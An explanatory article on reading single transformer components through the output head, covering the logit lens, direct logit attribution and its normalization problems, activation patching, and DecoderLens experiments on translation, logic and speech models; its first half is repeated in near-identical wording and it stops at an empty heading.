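# Reading Out Single Hidden Components Through a Model's Output Head

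## Reading one component through a model's output head

The output head of a neural network is its last stage, which turns the network's internal numbers into a usable output, such as a word, a score or a picture. It normally operates on the finished hidden state, the vector of numbers that all the earlier stages build up. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, also apply it to one component at a time, leaving out the others or holding them fixed. If the output head gives the word "Paris" a high score when applied to a single component alone, that is some evidence about what the component contributes.

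The method uses the model's existing output head, so it needs no further training, and its results come in a vocabulary that people understand. However, the output head is trained on complete hidden states, not single components, so the reading of a component depends on how the researcher treats the rest of the hidden state. Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

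### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each input token and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers, while the largest has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers.

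Each layer has two blocks. The attention block carries information between token positions. It contains several attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, and multiplies the result by matrices learned in training. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and uses a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small.

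Each attention or feed-forward block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and every token position has its own stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centres its account of transformers on this sum. It also shows that the heads within a layer are additive. The textbook description joins the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own smaller matrix and adding each resulting vector to the stream. After the last layer, the stream is therefore the embedding plus one vector per head and one per feed-forward block. A feed-forward vector can be split further into one vector per neuron, and a head's vector into one per source position. Any of these pieces can count as a component.

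The output head then processes the vector in two steps. The first step is normalization. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square. The second step multiplies the normalized vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token. The dot product of the normalized vector with a token's column is that token's logit, its score before the softmax function converts all the scores into probabilities.

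All of this is linear except the final softmax and the division in the normalization. Both cause difficulties below, especially the division.

### The logit lens

In August 2020 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried the output head on the residual stream of GPT-2 at intermediate layers. If $h_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, the logit lens is

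$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U .$$

Very early layers often gave nonsense, somewhat later ones gave words of the right kind, and from about the middle of the network on, the guesses were usually close to the final one. In the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the text "model with 175" is followed by "billion". At that point, a middle layer's top guess was "million" and the final guess was a comma. But when the text called for repeating the rare word "plasma", the word appeared only in the very last layers.

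This method is not guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would produce gibberish. Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why real models mostly stay in one coordinate system. Each layer only adds to the stream, so leaving the coordinates alone is easy to learn, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Nostalgebraist also warned that the activations probably hold information that scores over tokens cannot express.

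The final stream equals $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, so applying the output head to $h_\ell$ amounts to setting those additions to zero. Even the plain logit lens therefore uses a neutral value, the value a researcher gives to masked parts, which here is zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) calls this choice "somewhat arbitrary" because if the later layers add something far from zero on average, the output head may depend on that average as a constant, and the lens removes it. The paper also reports representational drift, a change across layers in how the model encodes the same information.

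### Direct logit attribution

Since the stream is a sum, one can do better than cutting it off at some layer and give every component its own share of a final logit. This is direct logit attribution. Write the final stream as a sum of components $c$, with the embedding as one of them. Let $u_w$ be the unembedding column for token $w$, $\gamma$ the normalization's gain, and $s$ the number by which the normalization divided in the actual run. Then

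$$\text{logit}_w \;=\; \sum_{c} \frac{(\gamma \odot c)\cdot u_w}{s} \;+\; b_w ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $b_w$ collects the constants: the normalization's offset, projected onto $u_w$, and the unembedding's bias if it has one. (With LayerNorm, one first subtracts from each $c$ its own mean. That step is linear too.) Each term of the sum is one component's attribution, in logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the bare form $c \cdot u_w$ and the finer versions for single neurons and for single source positions within a head.

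Researchers often take the difference between two tokens' attributions, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". A single logit has no absolute meaning, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits is meaningful because it equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. Subtracting also removes whatever the two attributions have in common, so a component that only promotes city names in general gets a score near zero.

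It is easy to check that the component terms add up to the model's output. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) applies the split to reward models, which output one score for a piece of text, so a single weight vector replaces the unembedding matrix. Its tests require the component terms plus the bias to equal the model's score to floating-point precision. In a worked case in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), with one component per layer and the divisor fixed, the attributions summed to within 0.04 of an exact margin of 4.31 logits between two groups of tokens. The same case shows that a small total can hide large contributions that cancel. The last layer's attribution was only +0.7, but when the analysis split that layer's contribution into learned features, those for verifying and checking supplied +3.5 and others, chiefly for "assume" and related verbs, cancelled most of it.

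*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) used such a split to study prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b. Some heads drew on the subject and raised the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, including Rome and Italy. Others drew on the words "country of" and raised the scores of many countries, without favoring the right one. Most of these mechanisms could not have done the task alone. Italy scored highest because the separate contributions overlapped on it. A readout of one such head would have looked wrong or vague, even though the head contributed to the correct answer.

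*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why instructions to avoid something backfire, uses the formula above with an RMS divisor. In the last layers, attention began to lower the target word's logit while the feed-forward blocks kept raising it, most strongly at layer 27. A single logit lens reading per layer would have combined the two contributions.

The shares add up in logits but not in probabilities, because of the softmax. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022), Neel Nanda gives the example of a model that favours the right answer by 100 logits, with 100 components supplying one logit each. Removing any one of them hardly changes the probability, though together they account for all of it. In *IG-Lens*, Nguyen (2026) proposes a split that adds up in probabilities, by integrating along a path from layer to layer. Nguyen proves that each layer's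 share equals the change in the logit lens probability from the previously chosen layer, so any errors in the lens at those layers also affect the method.

### Three readings of one component

There are two ways to isolate a component at the output head. One is to project its vector alone, using the divisor from the real run. The other is to run the whole output stage, including normalization, with every other component set to a neutral value. The two methods can give very different results, as a small example shows.

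Suppose a stream holds two numbers and is the sum of two components, $c_1=(2,0)$ and $c_2=(1,4)$, so it equals $(3,4)$. Normalization divides a vector by its length, which is RMSNorm up to a constant. The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, whose logits are the first and second coordinates of the normalized vector. The length of $(3,4)$ is 5, so the logits are 0.6 and 0.8 and the model picks B. The table shows this result, followed by three readings of $c_1$.

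| Procedure | Vector | Divisor | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| $c_1$ alone, divisor frozen | (2, 0) | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $c_2$ at zero, divisor recomputed | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $c_2$ at an average of (1, 2), divisor recomputed | (3, 2) | 3.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

With the divisor frozen at 5, $c_1$ contributes (0.4, 0) and $c_2$ contributes (0.2, 0.8), which add up to the model's actual logits, (0.6, 0.8). This method is called direct logit attribution.

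Setting $c_2$ to zero and recomputing leaves the same vector, (2, 0), but divides it by its own length, so the reading is (1, 0). A's logit is now higher than in the full model. A bigger problem is that the reading no longer depends on the size of $c_1$. If $c_1$ were (0.02, 0), a tiny part of the stream, the reading would still be (1, 0). A recomputed readout against zero therefore shows a component's direction but not how much it matters.

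In the last row, $c_2$ is set to (1, 2), which we suppose is its average over many inputs. A scores higher than B, 0.83 to 0.55, but all of B's score and part of A's come from the average rather than from $c_1$. To see what $c_1$ adds, we need to compare these scores with those for (1, 2) alone, which are 0.45 for A and 0.89 for B. Against this background, $c_1$ raises A by 0.38 and lowers B by 0.34, which puts A ahead. It could not put A ahead in the real run, because on this input $c_2$ pushed B twice as hard as it does on average.

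All three are valid. They differ in what they put around $c_1$ and in whether $c_1$ can change the divisor. Researchers have measured which neutral value works best in practice.

### What freezing the divisor leaves out

We get a fourth number by removing $c_1$ from the full model and keeping $c_2$ fixed. The stream is then (1, 4), with length 4.12, and the logits are 0.24 for A and 0.97 for B. Including $c_1$ therefore raises A's logit by 0.36 and lowers B's by 0.17. It lowers B's logit even though its second coordinate is zero, because it makes the stream longer and normalization then shrinks every coordinate more.

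Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, define the direct effect of a component in just this way. With $r$ for the final stream,

$$\text{DE}(c) = \text{Norm}(r)\,W_U - \text{Norm}(r-c)\,W_U ,$$

and they treat direct logit attribution, with its stored divisor, as an approximation to it. They compared the two for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, for the logit of the correct next token. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a wide confidence interval of 30% to 66%. Then they removed normalization from the model. They replaced the divisor with a constant, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuned the model in between so that it could adjust. In the resulting model, whose language modelling was only slightly worse, the gap was exactly zero. A control model with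 the same amount of fine-tuning and its normalization intact had a gap of 58%, so the fine-tuning was not the cause.

A gap of half the effect is large for a method that people often treat as exact, though I would not call all of it error.

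## Reading one component through a model's output head

The output head of a neural network is its last stage, which turns the network's internal numbers into a usable output such as a word, a score or a picture. It normally operates on the finished hidden state, the vector of numbers that all the earlier stages have built up together. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, also apply the head to one internal component at a time, leaving out the others or holding them at a fixed value. If the head gives the word "Paris" a high score when applied to a single component, that is some evidence about what the component contributes.

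The method takes little extra work because the output head already exists and needs no further training, and its results come in a vocabulary that people understand. But training fits the output head only to complete hidden states, so the reading of a fragment depends on how the researcher treats the rest of the state. Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

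### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each input token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers, while the largest has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers.

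Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block carries information between token positions. It contains several attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there, and multiplies the result by matrices learned in training. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and uses a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small.

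The attention and feed-forward blocks each add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, with one stream per token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their account of transformers around this sum in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They also showed that the heads within a layer are additive. Textbooks describe joining the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix, but this is equivalent to giving each head its own smaller matrix and adding the resulting vectors to the stream. After the last layer, the stream is therefore the embedding plus one vector from each head and each feed-forward block. A feed-forward vector can be split further into one vector per neuron, and a head's vector into one per source position. Any of these pieces can count as a component.

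The output head then normalizes the stream and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 normalizes with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. The unembedding matrix has one column per vocabulary token. The dot product of the normalized vector with a token's column is that token's logit, its score before the softmax function converts all the scores into probabilities.

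All of this is linear except the final softmax and the division in the normalization. Both complicate what follows, the division more than the softmax.

### The logit lens

A pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried the output head on the residual stream of GPT-2 at intermediate layers. If $h_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, the logit lens is

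$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U .$$

Very early layers often gave nonsense, somewhat later ones gave words of the right kind, and from about the middle of the network on, the guesses were usually close to the final one. One test passage, from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, contains the phrase "model with 175 billion". After "175", an intermediate guess was "million" and the final guess was a comma. But when the correct next word was a repeat of the rare word "plasma", it appeared only in the very last layers.

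This method is not guaranteed to work. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, in which case the logit lens would return gibberish. Real models probably stay in one coordinate system for two reasons. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so leaving the coordinates unchanged is easy to learn, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. nostalgebraist also cautioned that the activations probably hold other information that scores over tokens cannot express.

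The final stream equals $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, so applying the output head to $h_\ell$ is equivalent to setting those additions to zero. Even the plain logit lens therefore involves a neutral value, the value that a researcher gives to the masked parts, which in this case is zero. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) called this choice "somewhat arbitrary". If the later layers add something far from zero on average, the model may rely on that average as a constant, and the lens removes it. They also found representational drift, a change across layers in how the model encodes the same information.

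### Direct logit attribution

Since the stream is a sum, one can do better than cutting it off at some layer and give every component its own share of a final logit. This is direct logit attribution. Write the final stream as a sum of components $c$, with the embedding as one of them. Let $u_w$ be the unembedding column for token $w$, $\gamma$ the normalization's gain, and $s$ the number by which the normalization divided in the actual run. Then

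$$\text{logit}_w \;=\; \sum_{c} \frac{(\gamma \odot c)\cdot u_w}{s} \;+\; b_w ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $b_w$ collects the constants: the normalization's offset, projected onto $u_w$, and the unembedding's bias if it has one. (With LayerNorm, one first subtracts from each $c$ its own mean. That step is linear too.) Each term of the sum is one component's attribution, in logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the bare form $c \cdot u_w$ and the finer versions for single neurons and for single source positions within a head.

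Researchers often take the difference between two tokens' attributions, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning, but the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities. Subtracting also cancels whatever the component adds to both logits, so a component that only promotes city names in general gets a score near zero.

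The component terms should add up to the model's output, which is easy to check. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) applies the split to reward models, which output one score for a piece of text, so a single weight vector replaces the unembedding matrix. Its tests require the component terms plus the bias to equal the model's score to floating-point precision. In a worked case in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), with the divisor fixed, the attributions summed to within 0.04 of the exact margin of 4.31 logits. The same case shows that a small total can hide large contributions that cancel. The last layer's attribution was only +0.7, but when that layer's contribution was split into learned features, those for verifying and checking contributed +3.5, and others, including features for "assume" and related verbs, cancelled most of it.

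*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) applied this split to prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b. Some heads used the subject and raised the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, including Rome and Italy. Others used the words "country of" and raised the scores of many countries, without favoring the right one. Most of these mechanisms could not have done the task alone. The model answered "Italy" because their separate contributions coincided on that word. A readout of one such head would have looked wrong or vague, even though the head contributed to the correct answer.

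*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why instructions to avoid something backfire, uses the formula above with an RMS divisor. In the last layers, attention's contributions to the target word's logit turned negative, while the feed-forward blocks' contributions stayed positive and grew sharply toward layer 27. A single logit lens reading per layer would have combined these contributions.

The components' shares add up in logits but not in probabilities, because the softmax is nonlinear. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022), Neel Nanda gives the example of a model that favours the right answer by 100 logits, with 100 components supplying one logit each. Removing any one of them hardly changes the probability, though together they account for all of it. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) integrates along a path from layer to layer to produce shares that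 do add up in probabilities. Nguyen proves that each layer's share equals the change in the logit lens probability since the previously chosen layer, so any errors in the lens at those layers carry over to the shares.

### Three readings of one component

There are two ways to isolate a component at the output head. One is to project its vector alone, using the normalization divisor from the real run. The other is to run the whole output stage, including normalization, with every other component set to a neutral value. The two methods can give very different results, as a small example shows.

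In this example, the stream is a vector of two numbers, the sum of the components $c_1=(2,0)$ and $c_2=(1,4)$, so it equals $(3,4)$. Normalization divides a vector by its length, which is RMSNorm up to a constant. The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, whose logits are the first and second coordinates of the normalized vector. Since $(3,4)$ has length 5, the logits are 0.6 and 0.8, and the model picks B. The table gives this result and then three readings of $c_1$.

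| Procedure | Vector | Divisor | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| $c_1$ alone, divisor frozen | (2, 0) | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $c_2$ at zero, divisor recomputed | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $c_2$ at an average of (1, 2), divisor recomputed | (3, 2) | 3.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

With the divisor frozen at 5, $c_1$ gets (0.4, 0) and $c_2$ gets (0.2, 0.8), which add up to the model's real logits. This method is called direct logit attribution, and each reading is a component's share of those logits.

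If we set $c_2$ to zero and recompute, the vector is still (2, 0), but it is now divided by its own length, so the reading is (1, 0). A's logit is higher than in the full model. A bigger problem is that the reading no longer depends on the size of $c_1$. If $c_1$ were (0.02, 0), a tiny part of the stream, the reading would still be (1, 0). A recomputed readout against zero therefore shows a component's direction but not how much the component matters.

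In the last row, $c_2$ is set to its average over many inputs, (1, 2). A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.55, but all of B's score and part of A's come from that average rather than from $c_1$. The average alone gives 0.45 for A and 0.89 for B, so adding $c_1$ raises A by 0.38, lowers B by 0.34, and puts A ahead. In the real run, $c_1$ could not put A ahead because $c_2$ pushed B twice as hard on this input as it does on average.

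All three are valid. They differ in what surrounds $c_1$ and in whether $c_1$ can change the divisor. Researchers have measured which neutral value works best in practice.

### What freezing the divisor leaves out

We get a fourth number by removing $c_1$ from the full model and leaving $c_2$ unchanged. The stream is then (1, 4), with length 4.12, and the logits are 0.24 for A and 0.97 for B. Including $c_1$ therefore raises A's logit by 0.36 and lowers B's by 0.17. It lowers B's logit even though its second coordinate is zero, because it lengthens the stream, and normalization divides every coordinate by that length.

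Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compute the direct effect of a component in just this way. With $r$ for the final stream,

$$\text{DE}(c) = \text{Norm}(r)\,W_U - \text{Norm}(r-c)\,W_U ,$$

and they treat direct logit attribution, with its stored divisor, as an approximation to it. They compared the two for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, for the logit of the correct next token. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a wide confidence interval of 30% to 66%. Then they removed normalization from the model: they replaced the divisor with a constant, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuned in between so that the model could adjust. In the resulting model, whose language modelling was only slightly worse, the gap was zero. A control model with the same amount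 of fine-tuning and its normalization intact had a gap of 58%, so the fine-tuning was not what closed it.

A gap of half the effect is large for a method that people often treat as exact, but not all of it is error. The frozen reading measures each component's share of the logit, so the readings should add up to the total, whereas direct effects measure what happens when a component is removed and need not add up. In the example, the direct effects of $c_1$ and $c_2$ on A are +0.36 and −0.40, which sum to −0.04 even though the logit is 0.6. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) fixes the divisor to preserve additivity. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives another reason to fix it, which is that with a live divisor, removing one component amplifies all the rest and makes the missing component look less important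 than it was.

Frozen readings mislead most clearly about components that mainly change the length of the stream. Suppose a third component, (3, 4), joins the other two. The stream becomes (6, 8) and the divisor 10. Frozen attribution gives the third component (0.3, 0.4), half of each logit, even though the logits are still 0.6 and 0.8. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, found this problem in a video classifier that normalizes before its final weights. The logit did not respond to 32–44% of the readout direction. They therefore project each block's contribution onto the logit's actual sensitivity, averaged over the block's update. A single gradient at the end would not be enough, because a typical block moves the stream by about 24% of its length and the first block by 97%.

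The opposite failure is a component that changes the logits but has a frozen reading of zero. If the stream has a third coordinate that neither token uses, adding the component (0, 0, 12) to (3, 4, 0) increases the length from 5 to 13 and lowers the logits to 0.23 and 0.31. B's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08, yet the component's frozen reading is zero for both tokens. Stolfo, Wu, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) describe neurons of this kind in language models. These "entropy neurons" have unusually large weights, add vectors that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, and scale the logits down through the final LayerNorm. When Baroni and colleagues held three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average values, the model's predictions got worse. The same intervention had no effect in the version without normalization.

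### Direct and total effects

So far the later layers have played no part. But a component's vector also enters every layer above it, and those layers compute with it. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, puts this in one line, leaving normalization aside. If $a$ is a head's output and $R(a)$ is what the subsequent computation adds, then

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a).$$

The first term is the direct effect, and the second is the indirect effect. The total effect is how much the output changes when the component changes and everything downstream changes in response.

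The two can have opposite signs. Suppose that $c_2$ in the example comes from a later layer, which computes its second coordinate by doubling the first coordinate of $c_1$. The numbers in the table don't change, since twice 2 is 4. But removing $c_1$ before that layer runs changes $c_2$ to (1, 0) and the logits to 1 and 0, so A wins. The total effect of $c_1$ was therefore −0.4 on A's logit and +0.8 on B's. The model picks B because of $c_1$, even though every reading at the output head showed $c_1$ favouring A.

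Activation patching measures a component's total effect on the output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", replaces one component's activation in the second run with its activation from the first, and lets the remaining layers compute. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that activation contributes to the difference between the two answers. The replacement can also be an average over many prompts, zero, or the activation from a noisy version of the input. Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeros and noise may push the model into states that never arise naturally, which undermines conclusions about the component. Path patching refines the method by passing the replacement along chosen routes only, so researchers can separate a head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through a later feed-forward block.

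Direct and total effects are easy to confuse. Nguyen recommends direct logit attribution to readers who want a layer's total causal effect, which the method cannot measure. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* reports the two separately, giving attributions computed with the divisor fixed and the model's accuracy in a rerun with one block's output set to its mean. Direct readings are useful mostly because they take less compute. One run of the model gives the attribution of every component, while patching requires a new run for each component tested.

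## Encoder layers read through the decoder: DecoderLens

Direct logit attribution and the logit lens need a residual stream that runs from the input to the output head. Many translation and speech recognition models do not have one because they consist of two stacks of layers, an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. Each stack has its own residual stream, and the encoder's does not reach the output head.

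An encoder takes in the whole input at once, so each position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones. The decoder produces one token at a time, like the language models described above, but each of its layers has an extra block called cross-attention. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) explains that this block takes its keys and values (the vectors that attention compares and sums, respectively) from the encoder's final state. *WhiSQA* (2025) predicts audio quality using a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, in which that state is 1,500 vectors for 30 seconds of sound.

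Encoder vectors reach the decoder's stream only through the cross-attention matrices, and training never applies the unembedding matrix to them. Multiplying an encoder vector by the unembedding matrix would therefore give meaningless numbers. It is impossible when the encoder and decoder use vectors of different sizes, as in one model discussed below, whose vectors have 128 numbers in the encoder and 64 in the decoder.

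Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, get around this by using the entire decoder as the output head. Let $\text{Enc}(x)_i$ be the encoder's vectors after layer $i$, one per input position, and let $f$ be the normalization that follows the last encoder layer, $n$. The model normally computes $\text{Dec}(f(\text{Enc}(x)_n))$. DecoderLens computes

$$\text{DecoderLens}(x, i) = \text{Dec}\big(f(\text{Enc}(x)_i)\big).$$

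Every decoder layer attends to the vectors from encoder layer $i$, and the decoder generates a complete output as usual. Like the logit lens, this method reads out the whole sum up to layer $i$, with all later contributions set to zero. Diffusion Lens applies the same idea to image generators.

*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to speech models under the name Encoder Lens, and found that the decoder had trouble producing coherent text without the normalization $f$. The normalization is also easy to get wrong. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) points out that in T5, a widely used encoder-decoder model, the final hidden state is already normalized while the intermediate ones are not. Anyone who compares them without normalizing the intermediate states will mistake a change of scale for a change of content.

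### Capitals

Langedijk and colleagues first asked Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the trivia question "What is the capital of X?" for all 193 member states of the United Nations. They tested three model sizes, from 0.78 to 11.3 billion parameters, each with 24 encoder layers, and asked each question both with normal capitalization and in lower case.

In all three models, an intermediate layer beat the top layer on capitalized prompts, while the top layer was always best on lower-case ones. Langedijk and colleagues suspect that tokenization causes the difference. The model splits 188 of the 193 lower-case country names into several tokens, but only 87 of the capitalized ones, and the encoder may need more layers to combine the tokens.

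The DecoderLens paper concludes that Flan-T5 encodes geographical knowledge better in the middle of the encoder than at the top, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the question about Colombia gave "The capital of Colombia is Bogotá." at layer 12, "Colombians are a very friendly people." at layer 16, "Buenos Aires" at layer 19 and "bogota" at layer 24. The encoder may have lost the fact and recovered it, but it is at least as likely that the decoder decoded the states from layers 16 and 19 poorly. The fact might not be in the encoder at all, because the decoder has its own feed-forward blocks and might be able to supply "Bogotá" from an encoder state that clearly conveys "capital" and "Colombia".

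### Logic formulas, layer by layer

In the second experiment, Langedijk and colleagues trained small models from scratch on propositional logic, where answers are easy to check. The input is a formula with up to five variables, a to e, and the output is an assignment that makes it true, such as "a 0 b 1" for a false and b true. The answer can omit variables that make no difference. The encoder and decoder have six layers each, and the full model is right on 93% of new formulas.

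The table gives the DecoderLens output at each layer for two formulas. The first is true when b is false and at least one of a and c is true. The second uses XOR (⊕), which requires exactly one of a and d to be true. Correct answers are in italics.

| Encoder layer | ¬b ∧ (c ∨ a) | ¬d ⊕ ¬a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | a 0 b 1 e 0 | a 1 b 1 c 1 e 1 |
| 1 | a 1 b 1 e 0 | a 1 b 1 d 1 e 1 |
| 2 | *a 1 b 0 c 1* | a 0 d 0 e 0 |
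| 3 | *a 1 b 0 c 1* | a 0 b 0 d 0 |
| 4 | *a 1 b 0 c 1* | *a 0 d 1* |
| 5 | *a 1 b 0* | *a 0 d 1* |
| 6 | *b 0 c 1* | *a 0 d 1* |

At layer 3, the answer to the XOR formula makes both a and d false, which would be correct if the formula were "not d and not a". Langedijk and colleagues call such answers local because each variable's value depends on whether it has a negation sign, regardless of the operator between the variables. Layer 3 could already solve plain conjunctions of four variables, where the local answer is correct, but it failed on formulas with XOR. When a formula had two parts, layer 3 gave a local answer to at least one of them in 87% of cases and to both in 53%.

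Layer 4 brought the largest improvement on the harder formulas, though nested XORs remained difficult. The last two layers mostly refined the answer. In about a fifth of cases, their answer was the previous layer's with some variables removed, as in the first column at layer 5.

The correct answer at layer 2 in the first column could easily be a lucky guess. Each of the five variables can be true, false or absent, so there are $3^5 - 1 = 242$ possible non-empty answers, and on average 29% of them satisfy a given formula. The embedding layer and the first two layers scored below 29%, though nearly all their wrong answers were in the correct format. When Langedijk and colleagues fed the decoder random noise, it still listed variables and truth values in the correct order, so a well-formed answer is no evidence that the encoder layer holds any information about the formula. The result for layer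 3 is more convincing because the other layers gave local answers much less often, and the decoder's guessing alone would not explain that difference.

### Translation

For translation, Langedijk and colleagues used NLLB-600M, a Meta model with 12 encoder layers that covers over 200 languages. They translated 1,012 sentences between English and three languages with plenty of training data (French, Italian and Dutch) and two with little (Xhosa and Zulu).

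Early layers produced fluent, repetitive text with little connection to the source. One Dutch sentence about an animal's plumage opens with "According to scientists", but the English readouts from layers 1 and 2 both opened with "According to the Bible". For an English sentence about a man called Siminoff appearing on the shopping channel QVC, the layer 4 readout was French text about a television channel being put up for sale. The name Siminoff appeared at layer 5, "shopping" at layer 7, and the "late" of "late 2017" only at layer 11. Unlike fluent French, the name is good evidence of what the encoder state conveyed, because the decoder could hardly have produced it otherwise.

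Translation quality rose quickly about halfway through the encoder, except for translation into Xhosa and Zulu. With English as the source, the encoder's input and layer outputs are the same whether the target is French or Zulu, because NLLB gives the target language's label only to the decoder. The difference therefore has to come from the decoder, not from a need for more encoder layers. Langedijk and colleagues also suspect the decoder, which may handle unfamiliar encoder states poorly when it was trained on little text in the target language.

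### Speech

The last of the four experiments tested three sizes of Whisper on 100 recordings in each of nine languages. Whisper can transcribe speech or translate it into English, so the same recordings served for both tasks. Usable transcriptions appeared at earlier encoder layers than usable translations.

In one example, Whisper-medium, which has 24 encoder layers, was given a recording of the sentence "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy". Layers 1 to 7 produced no text. Layer 9 produced "tornado", layer 12 a rambling sentence about being a fan of a channel, and layer 14 "tony i am glad you are here". Layer 15 produced the whole sentence with one mistake, "not news" for "not in use", which layer 21 corrected. Most recordings followed the same pattern of empty output, then irrelevant words, then a nearly correct transcript.

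It seems likely that information accumulates gradually, rather than all at layer 15, and that the decoder can use it only once the encoder state is close enough to what it received in training. "Tornado" and "tony" begin with the same consonant as "turning", which suggests that some of the sound was getting through earlier. This mismatch between encoder states and what the decoder was trained on is the representational drift that Belrose and colleagues found in language models, and Langedijk and colleagues name it as the main weakness of their method.

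Later measurements support the view that a layer with an empty readout can still hold information. Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the encoder of the larger Whisper-large-v3. A probe at layer 5 identified a speaker's accent from four options with 59.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. When read through the decoder, layers 0 to 22 of the same encoder produced mostly empty strings or punctuation. The probe result does not show that layer 5 also held the speaker's words.

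### What the decoder produces without the encoder's help

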